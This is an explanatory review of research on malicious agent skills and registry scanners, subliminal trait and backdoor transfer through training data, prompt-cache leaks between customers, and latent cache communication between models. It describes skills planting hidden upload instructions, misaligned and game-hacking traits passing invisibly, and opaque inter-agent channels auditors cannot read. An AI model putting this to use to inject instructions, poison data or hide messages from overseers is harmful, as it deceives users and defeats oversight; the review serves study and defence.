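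The tool found a close match for 66.8% of 137,470 skills from SkillsMP. In 95.3% of the 1.06 million matching pairs, the two skills belonged to different authors. Only 14.6% of skills were redundant exact copies, so a registry that compared hashes would miss most of the similar ones.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not prove copying, because two people may write similar instructions independently. The number of matches may also be too high. The researchers tested the tool on 300 pairs, half of them unrelated, and about 98% of its matches were correct at the strict setting used for the survey. But the survey scored about 5 billion pairs, nearly all unrelated. If the tool wrongly matched one in every 10,000 unrelated pairs, the test would probably not reveal the problem, yet the survey would include about 500,000 false matches, almost half of all the matches reported.

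The rate of exact copying is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues report that only 0.52% of records in their later, larger snapshot of the same registry were identical to another record. Neither study explains the difference.

### Removing malicious skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, published in February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how many skills are deliberately harmful. They collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and a second registry, skills.rest, and searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds on an isolated machine stocked with fake passwords, to see whether it tried to steal them or contact undisclosed addresses. Of these candidates, 762 showed warning signs. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection.

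One of the 157 malicious skills was a near-perfect copy of a skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a 484-line file, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file to an outside server. A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, each posing as a different brand's product, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

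The true number is higher than 157. The researchers checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. Most of the others in the sample contained code that only runs under certain conditions and had not run within 60 seconds.

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills, and all were eventually "removed or deindexed". SkillsMP and skills.rest mainly index files stored on GitHub, so taking down a listing may not delete the file, and it does not affect any copies elsewhere.

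Jia and colleagues found such copies in the SkillsMP data from June. Security researchers had already reported two malicious skills, clawhub1 and clawbhub, under the publisher name zaycv. Another publisher's repository contained copies of both, and other skills could depend on those copies. Liu and colleagues withheld the names of their 157, so outsiders cannot tell whether copies of any of those remain too. The two findings are compatible, because a registry can act on every report it receives and still contain copies that nobody has reported.

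However, malicious code does not necessarily spread as widely as the skill around it. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed the same password-stealing program. These skills had many close matches, but both skills contained the harmful command in only three of those matches. Most of the matching skills shared only the legitimate text, which the attackers had probably copied. A registry that deleted every close match to a malicious skill would therefore delete many harmless ones.

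When a registry links to a skill's original repository instead of copying it, users get later fixes, but they can also get malicious code if an attacker takes over the repository. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could take over while skill registries still linked to them. This put 121 skills at risk, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

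### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from almost half to far below one per cent. Holzbauer and colleagues compiled the shares that three registries' own scanners flagged in March 2026. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, ran a fast first filter over an archive of one of these registries, ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent.

| Skills examined | What counts towards the rate | Share |
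|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, March 2026 | The registry's scanners raise an alarm | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh, March 2026 | The registry's scanners raise an alarm | 23.0% |
| SkillsDirectory, March 2026 | The registry's scanners raise an alarm | 6.0% |
| ClawHub archive, April 2026 | Hou and Yang's filter sends the skill for closer checks | 13.86% |
| SkillsMP and skills.rest, January 2026 | Liu and colleagues confirm malicious behaviour | 0.16% |

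The registries hold different skills, but the two ClawHub rows suggest that the checking method also matters a great deal. Some scanners flag any powerful command. Hou and Yang ran two rule-based scanners on 335 skills that human reviewers had judged harmless, and the scanners flagged 44.8% and 91.6% of them. Adding a language model does not necessarily help. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills, and 40 with its optional language model switched on.

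False alarms at this rate far outnumber the real cases. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, of which 16 are malicious, about the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner that catches all 16 but also flags 44.8% of the rest raises about 4,490 alarms. As a result, 45% of the skills appear malicious, although only about one alarm in 280 is correct.

Scanners raise many false alarms because they examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A command that reads a server's access keys looks alarming in a lone text file but is normal in a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding GitHub repositories and found that only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This percentage covers only flagged cases, so it does not estimate how many skills overall are malicious. The other 2,872 are not necessarily safe, since an attacker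 could write a convincing project around a harmful skill.

Scanners also miss skills that deserve attention. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two reviewers with security experience then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 21.67%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills for which the researchers had exact archived files, not to the whole registry. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the scanners disagree systematically because each inspects different parts of a skill.

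Even the ranking of scanners depends on which malicious skills are used to test them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines 703 malicious skills collected from public sources with 3,214 generated ones that cover a wider range of attacks. Two accounts had published 81% of the public ones, mostly as part of one cryptocurrency-theft campaign. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, ranked first on the public skills alone and near the bottom on the full set. The share of malicious skills it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two tests.

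User feedback is too sparse to fill the gap. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments.

### Manifests, lockfiles and audit commands

Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a typed manifest that separately lists the skills, packages and services a skill needs, with a source and version for each. Their analyser already generates such a record from existing skills, called a *SkillBOM* (a bill of materials for one skill). It converts to the two main standard formats, so existing software tools can read it. Jia and colleagues also propose a field that declares groups of mutually dependent skills, so an installer can refuse an incomplete or incompatible group.

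Developers would keep a *lockfile*, which records the exact version and source of everything they installed. In an example from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a skill called json-formatter accepts any version of file-manager from 2.0.0 upwards, and the lockfile records that the installer chose 2.1.0. A colleague who installs from the lockfile also gets 2.1.0, even if someone has since published a malicious 2.2.0.

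*Pinning* a version in this way would address a problem that Jia and colleagues found with axios, a package that attackers had once compromised. They counted 3,413 skills that led to axios, 98.01% of them only through dependencies, and traced the risk to installation commands that name no version. But pinning also preserves old faults, so they also propose an audit command, modelled on npm's, that would check every level of a skill's dependencies.

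Parts of this system exist. ClawHub records versions and lists the files in each one. The software company Vercel offers a tool that installs, updates and removes skills. The tool has an experimental lockfile, but a user has reported that installation drops part of a skill's source path. Jia and colleagues judged that such tools still lacked systematic dependency management and warnings about vulnerable dependencies. The skill format's maintainers clarified it in August 2026, but it still required only a name and a description.

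A lockfile written at installation would also be incomplete for some skills. Agents open files and follow references as a task requires, so the full set of dependencies may not exist when a skill starts to run. For a complete record, an operator would also have to log what the agent loads while it works.

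## Traits that pass between models through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. A reviewer can find and delete private data, errors or offensive passages in that text, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can also acquire traits of the teacher that have no visible connection to the text. They called this *subliminal learning* and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026.

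### An experiment with lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it. They tell an ordinary chat model, the teacher, that it loves cats, using a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, so a line of its output might read "845, 778, 982". A program deletes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Finally, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

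Training raised the share of answers containing "cat" from 9.5% to as much as 39.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion weights. Nief and colleagues asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each, and repeated most experiments on six separately generated datasets.

Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the experiment needs a control. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues generated control data by giving the same prompts to the same model without the trait. They also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. In GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, shuffling sharply reduced the transfer. Most of the signal in that model therefore depended on the order of the numbers rather than on a few numbers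 that stood for the animal.

The trait can also be harmful. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) note that the traits Cloud and colleagues transferred included *misaligned* behaviour, which conflicts with the developers' intentions. A student could inherit such behaviour from a dataset that contains no misaligned output.

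*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result to more complex traits. Students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2% of games. Training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. A backdoor also partly transferred, although the student's training data contained neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour.

### The theorem

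Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. Let θ0 be the weights from which both models start. The teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ_T. The student, still at θ0, then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which changes its weights by Δ_S. Under these conditions

Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is positive, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. If it is zero, the student moves at right angles to that direction, and a negative total would mean it moves away. The inputs can be anything, even if unrelated to what the teacher learned.

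*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives equations from which the result follows in a few lines. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's step, Δ_T, changes its outputs by about JΔ_T. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its step is η JᵀJΔ_T. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of the two steps is then η times the squared length of JΔ_T, which cannot be negative.

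Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, from which it computes a number score, u + v, and an owl score, 2u + v. Both weights start at 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. A developer trains the teacher to raise its owl score. One training step adds 0.2 to u and 0.1 to v, because u has twice as much influence on the owl score. The teacher's number score is now 2.3 and its owl score is 3.5.

The student starts at (1, 1) and trains only on the teacher's number score. Its number score starts 0.3 below the teacher's, and both weights affect that score equally, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises each weight by 0.03. The student's owl score rises from 3 to 3.09, although no training example involved it. The dot product is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.009. If training continues until the student's number score matches the teacher's 2.3, its owl score reaches 3.45, close to the teacher's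 3.5.

A second student starts at (0, 3). It has the same owl score, 3, but its number score is 3, 0.7 higher than the teacher's. One training step lowers each weight by 0.07, which reduces its owl score to 2.79, further from the teacher's. The guarantee fails because the two models started from different weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish how far the student moves, and a dot product of zero would satisfy it. It also covers only one small step, while real training takes many, and J changes as the weights change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the theorem a local statement, which does not guarantee that later steps still point towards the teacher.

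The animal experiments differ from the theorem in two further ways. In the prompted version, the system prompt alone produces the trait, so the teacher's weights never change. The student also trains on the numbers the teacher picked rather than on the teacher's full set of probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is expected when a student has all the probabilities, but is harder to explain when it has only the chosen words or numbers.

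Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. They used a small network of about 270,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three more with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits through the ten outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55.28% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

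The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The alignment averaged only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component pointing towards better recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This weak but persistent alignment therefore caused the transfer in this network. The experiment does not show that the same is true of a language model with billions of weights.

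### Dependence on adapters and prompts

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, the adapter method. They trained student models with adapters of different ranks (the rank sets how many numbers an adapter contains) and measured how often the students' answers contained the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
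|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 2.1% |

The effect was usually strongest at middle ranks, though the best rank differed between animals. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The counts may miss some related answers because the test searched for the animal's exact name. Students of a wolf teacher often answered "wolverine", which did not count.

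The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. One student was trained on a wolf teacher's numbers with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. "Wolf" appeared in 97.9% of its answers when it was tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tests a model under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another. Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee transfer, however, since the ChatGPT prompt produced almost no "cat" answers at any rank.

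Nief and colleagues traced much of this dependence to single words. In a student trained with the default prompt, they switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen". This recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it off at that word and on everywhere else removed most of the effect.

These results show that the effect is fragile in Qwen, but not that it needs an adapter. The paper lists only one learning rate and 10,000 examples for each dataset, so full fine-tuning might give a different result with other settings. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights. They used the simplest form of gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than the usual method. Both findings could hold if full fine-tuning transfers traits under a narrower range of conditions than adapter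 training does.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights. Together with the theorem, this suggested that a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a student from a different family. Tang and colleagues tested that idea on Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose makers publish how they trained them.

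Researchers fine-tuned each teacher model to name a particular animal, used it to generate lists of numbers, and trained student models on 10,000 of those lists. Control students trained on lists from a model without this fine-tuning. The researchers varied the training settings widely and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
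|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million and with 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Here "initial weights" means the random numbers a base model's weights are set to before training. Only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's condition, because models with the same initial weights end up with different weights if they train on data in a different order. Transfer in the other rows does not contradict the theorem, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

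The other rows do contradict the broader claim that transfer needs a shared starting point. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs exceeded every control. To estimate how many would do so by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels of treated and control students, and 95% of the shuffles gave 229 or fewer. But the typical effect between different models was small, so experiments with fewer runs could easily have missed it. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A developer would probably notice that damage and stop earlier.

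Tang and colleagues also disagree with the earlier shuffling result. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, so that no number depended on the one before. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models appear to differ in how much of the signal lies in the frequencies and how much in the order.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Models also became able to transmit a preference and to acquire one at different stages of their initial training. An auditor who finds little transfer from a model to a copy of itself therefore can't conclude that the model is a safe teacher for other models.

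Transfer was more consistent when the student received the teacher's probabilities. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models this way, partly because the student can learn the teacher's raised probability for "bear" even when no animal appears in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. Almost none remained when Pythia-160M was the teacher and Pythia-410M was the student.

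### How many weak signals add up

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give an explanation that does not require shared weights. They treat each system prompt as a push in some direction, and each question-and-answer pair as leaning slightly with or against that push. A list of numbers that a model wrote under a prompt about owls tends to lean slightly in the owl direction, and training a student model on many such lists moves it the same way. If questions and answers lean in roughly the same directions in different models, the trait can pass between them. Syla and Li assume this condition as a working hypothesis and do not prove it.

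Suppose each list is 1% more likely with the owl prompt than without it. A reader would find nothing, because a single list is almost no evidence of the prompt. But 10,000 lists together are 1.01^10,000 times more likely with the prompt, a number with 44 digits.

If this account is right, an attacker also doesn't need to write any data. Syla and Li start with an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers, like those developers use to make assistants helpful. Their method scores each example by how much a chosen system prompt would strengthen the preference, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. These examples are all genuine, so the trait comes only from how they were selected.

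*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking prose can also pass positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families. Tang and colleagues caution that prose can convey a trait through its meaning more easily than numbers can, so a filter may have missed a hint.

### Related traits move together

A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. They used five open models with about seven or eight billion weights each, and the teacher and student always came from the same base model. The training data included numbers, chemical symbols, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems.

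A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those, at least one of the answers that gained more was from the same group as the favourite, such as a similar colour or an animal of a related kind.

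The teacher's own trait still transferred far more often than chance would explain. It ranked first among 30 answers in the remaining 222 cases, whereas a random ranking would put it first in about 30 cases. An auditor who tests for one suspected trait may therefore find only a weak effect and miss a neighbouring trait that has grown.

Another apparent conflict may come from how researchers measure transfer. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhao and Zhong found related traits moving together in the same model. Nief and colleagues counted words in sampled answers. Zhao and Zhong compared probabilities before and after training, which can reveal a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% that would rarely show up in sampled answers.

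### Detection and prevention

Several defences work when the developer already knows what to look for. Removing the aligned part of each training step stopped the transfer in Kitkana and Arora's network, but they had to calculate that part from real digits. A company that does not suspect its teacher model of a particular trait has no equivalent to those digits. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* says that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training process will transfer.

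Kitkana and Arora also tried *liminal training*, which at first keeps the student's outputs close to those of its starting model, then gradually relaxes this constraint. The method had suppressed the trait in small language models, but in the digit network it lowered accuracy only from 55.28% to 48.97%, because the student caught up as the constraint weakened.

Changing the training data to stop traits from transferring has had mixed results. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that eliminated the transfer by ignoring the few positions where the teacher and student would predict different numbers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts and mixing data from several teachers can reduce transfer, but cites experiments in which traits and even backdoors survived filtering and paraphrasing. *Data attribution* estimates how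 much each training example contributed to a behaviour, so that a developer could delete the examples that contributed most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this method can't reliably filter out the transfer.

A developer with several datasets for the same task can use *consensus decoding*, which prevents a trait from appearing in the output if only a minority of the datasets carry it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this method does not stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

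Inspecting the trained student model is sometimes more effective than inspecting its training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's internal values before and after training can reveal the acquired behaviour. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) presents a detector for traits in the part of a model that turns internal values into words. Its AUROC is above 0.99, so it would rank an affected case above a clean one in more than 99% of pairs. This result applies only to the tested setting. The paper leaves behaviours that are located deeper in the model and appear only under certain conditions to be addressed through records of origin and governance.

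*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* proposes using the effect to audit models. An auditor who suspects a model of concealing something would distil a student from it and question the student. The student might acquire the concealed behaviour before the tendency to conceal it. The suspected model could defeat the test if it could control the hidden content of its outputs.

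### Recording where training data came from

Filtering training data can leave a trait in place, so an investigator who discovers a faulty teacher model needs to know which models trained on its outputs. Model pages on Hugging Face would seldom help, because few of them name their training data.

A useful record would list the model that generated each dataset and the base model of each student, since transfer is strongest when the two match. It would also need to include the generator's system prompt, because a prompt can introduce a trait without changing the weights. In the cat experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the public Qwen model, so an auditor who compared hashes of the weights would find a match and no sign of the trait.

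Testing the model that generates the training data (the teacher) for unwanted traits helps, but its answers are an incomplete guide to how much of a trait it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through documents that differed only in where the key sentences appeared. Teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees.

The records must also be correct. Tang and colleagues found that several published Pythia models had the same initial weights, although their makers had released them as having different ones. The team had to train two replacements before they could test whether shared initial weights mattered.

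## Models and users that share internal computations

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits only during training. While they run, AI systems can also share the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. A provider may reuse the numbers computed for one customer's request when processing another customer's, and researchers have built systems in which models send each other these numbers instead of text.

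### The key-value cache

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To choose the next token, the model compares a third list, the current token's *query*, with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token's value gets. For example, if two tokens have values of 4 and 8 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

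In most language models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache is large because every token adds a key and a value at each layer. In a model with 36 layers and 1,024 numbers in each key and each value, that comes to 73,728 numbers per token.

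A provider can also keep the cache after answering and reuse it for a later request that begins with the same text, which is called *prompt caching*. If a travel company puts the same 3,000 tokens of instructions before every customer's question, the provider processes the instructions once and afterwards processes only the questions. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models.

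A cached prompt gets a faster response. If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, a customer who gets an unusually fast response can infer that someone else recently sent the same text.

### Detecting a shared cache from outside

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for shared caches without help from the providers. They limited each answer to one token and measured how long it took to arrive.

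The researchers sent 5,000 random letters to time a request that could not be in the cache. To time one that might be, they sent a random prompt from one account up to 25 times, then sent a prompt from another account that matched the first 95% of the original. Some providers needed the repeats, probably because they spread requests over several servers with separate caches. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind of request in random order.

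If the two accounts do not share a cache, both kinds of request should take equally long, apart from noise. Gu and colleagues tested this null hypothesis with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the point where the two sets of times differ most. For example, if 70% of the possibly cached requests finish within 0.3 seconds but only 20% of the others do, the gap at that point is 0.5. They reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 times in each set, a gap of 0.3 is enough.

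In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers. For the chat models GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) and Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic), they found sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, as both companies' documentation stated.

A negative result is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens came from its cache, so the researchers knew it was caching, but they could not detect this from response times. Some of the other providers for which they detected no caching may also have been caching.

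OpenAI's sharing between customers affected an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Assuming that the model is a Transformer, the standard type of language model, its response times also showed that it processes each token using only the tokens before it, which OpenAI had not published. The model responded faster even when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. In some embedding models, every token's numbers depend on the whole text, so changing the ending changes all of them and leaves nothing to reuse.

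The embeddings also changed when the cache was in use, by about 0.0001 or less in each number. Gu and colleagues suggest that the provider stored the cache at lower precision. If so, one customer's request could very slightly alter another customer's later result, and the service would fail a strict test of isolation between customers.

The researchers notified the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

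### Gateways that pool their customers

Later audits found that customers can still share a cache when they reach a provider through an intermediary. OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, normally forwards its customers' requests under its own account, so a provider that separates caches by customer treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three shared a cache between accounts when accessed through OpenRouter, but none did when accessed directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq's service reported cached text for every matching request from a second account, and OpenAI's for 4.8%. OpenAI's rate is far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for a positive result, but the prompts were random, so even a few matches are hard to explain without sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers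 supplied their own provider credentials to OpenRouter.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses four requests to test whether two accounts share a cache. Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text from another account, Alice sends it again, and Bob sends a different text. If the service reports cached tokens for the second and third requests only, Alice and Bob share a cache. Alice's repeat shows whether the cache was working. Without it, zero cached tokens for Bob's first request could mean either that the accounts were isolated or that the provider had stored nothing.

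Researchers found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested on OpenRouter, and these 12 carried 33.7% of the traffic. They also connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five leaked information between customers who used the same credential.

A large gateway cannot easily fix this by opening more accounts. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let a customer buy extra organisations online. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so if a gateway has one organisation and more than 100 customers, some customers must share a workspace. The gateway could instead insert a marker unique to each customer, so that customers' texts no longer match from that point on. Placing the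 marker after any public instructions that many customers use would keep most of the savings. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

Reading a stranger's prompt is harder than confirming a guess about it. Gu and colleagues could not read one in practice, partly because every guess they sent was also cached. Sun and colleagues recovered, on one commercial route, eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted themselves. The text contained only 16 bits of information, far less than an ordinary sentence. In either case, a match shows only that some customer sent the text, not which one.

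### Passing a cache from one model to another

Commercial services routinely use prompt caching, but sending a cache from one model to another is still a research technique. None of the papers below reports a commercial service that uses it. Transferring caches requires access to both models' internals, so a customer who rents a model over the internet cannot set it up alone.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models, a sharer and a receiver. Both read the same question and build their own caches. The two models may split the text into tokens differently, so the system matches each of the receiver's tokens with the sharer's token that covers most of the same characters. It then pairs the layers, starting with the last layer of each model and working backwards until the model with fewer layers runs out. For each pair, a small trained network called a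 fuser computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sharer's cache)

A switch in each layer turns the correction on or off. The receiver then generates its answer from the new cache. Training updates only the fuser and leaves the weights of both models fixed.

Fu and colleagues compared Cache-to-Cache with a system in which the sharer writes a short analysis for the receiver to read. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different sharers, Cache-to-Cache was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate on average. It was also 3.46, 1.51 and 14.41 times as fast. The third sharer often didn't follow instructions and wrote far too much, which slowed the text system. The paper's headline speedup of 2.5 times matches the average for the first two sharers.

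It is less clear how much of the gain comes from communication. The next table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Receiver with text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with a second copy of the receiver as the sharer | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer | 48.0% |

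Using a fuser to connect the receiver to a copy of itself provides 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Connecting it to a different model instead adds only about 1.5 more. The comparison with text also favours the fuser, because the fuser was trained for the task and the text system had no training.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. In the simplest version, four copies of one model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question but writes no words. Normally a model turns the output of its last layer into a token and reads that token as its next input. LatentMAS instead multiplies the output by a fixed matrix, which makes it resemble an ordinary input, and feeds the result back into the model. The planner repeats this step up to 80 times.

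The system then copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's. The cache needs no conversion because the two agents have identical layers. The critic continues as though it had processed everything itself, then passes on its own cache. Only the solver writes text. Removing the planner's contribution later would require rerunning the critic, refiner and solver, since each computed its cache from what came before.

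Zou and colleagues report that with four agents in a chain, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate and 4 times faster than the same agents exchanging text, and used 70.8% fewer tokens. With three specialists reporting to a summariser, it was 4.6% more accurate and 4.3 times faster, and used 83.7% fewer tokens. The accuracy gains look smaller in the paper's detailed results, averaging about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists across 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models for each arrangement. Text was more accurate in several of these comparisons. The gains in speed are much larger and more consistent.

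### Swapping the message

Investigators could read the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in 2026. In LatentMAS, an auditor could read only the question and the answer, because everything in between consists of tens of thousands of numbers per token. The auditor can still test whether a message affected the receiving agent by replacing the message and running that agent again.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, did this with three published systems: LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which sends only some of the layers. They gave the sender four facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense word. The receiver saw only a question about these facts with four possible answers, so without the message it could only guess. The researchers then gave the receiver the correct cache, a cache from a different question, a cache with irrelevant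 facts, or a cache filled with zeros. The table shows the share of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

| Cache delivered | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| From a different question | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| With irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| All zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS passed on the private facts every time. When it delivered a cache from a different question, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched that question's facts, so the receiver was using the cache. KVComm passed on a little of the private information, and the test detected no specific information passing through Cache-to-Cache. But Fu and colleagues trained Cache-to-Cache's fuser on text that both models could read, so it had not learned to pass on private facts. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that Cache-to-Cache's benchmark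 gains are false.

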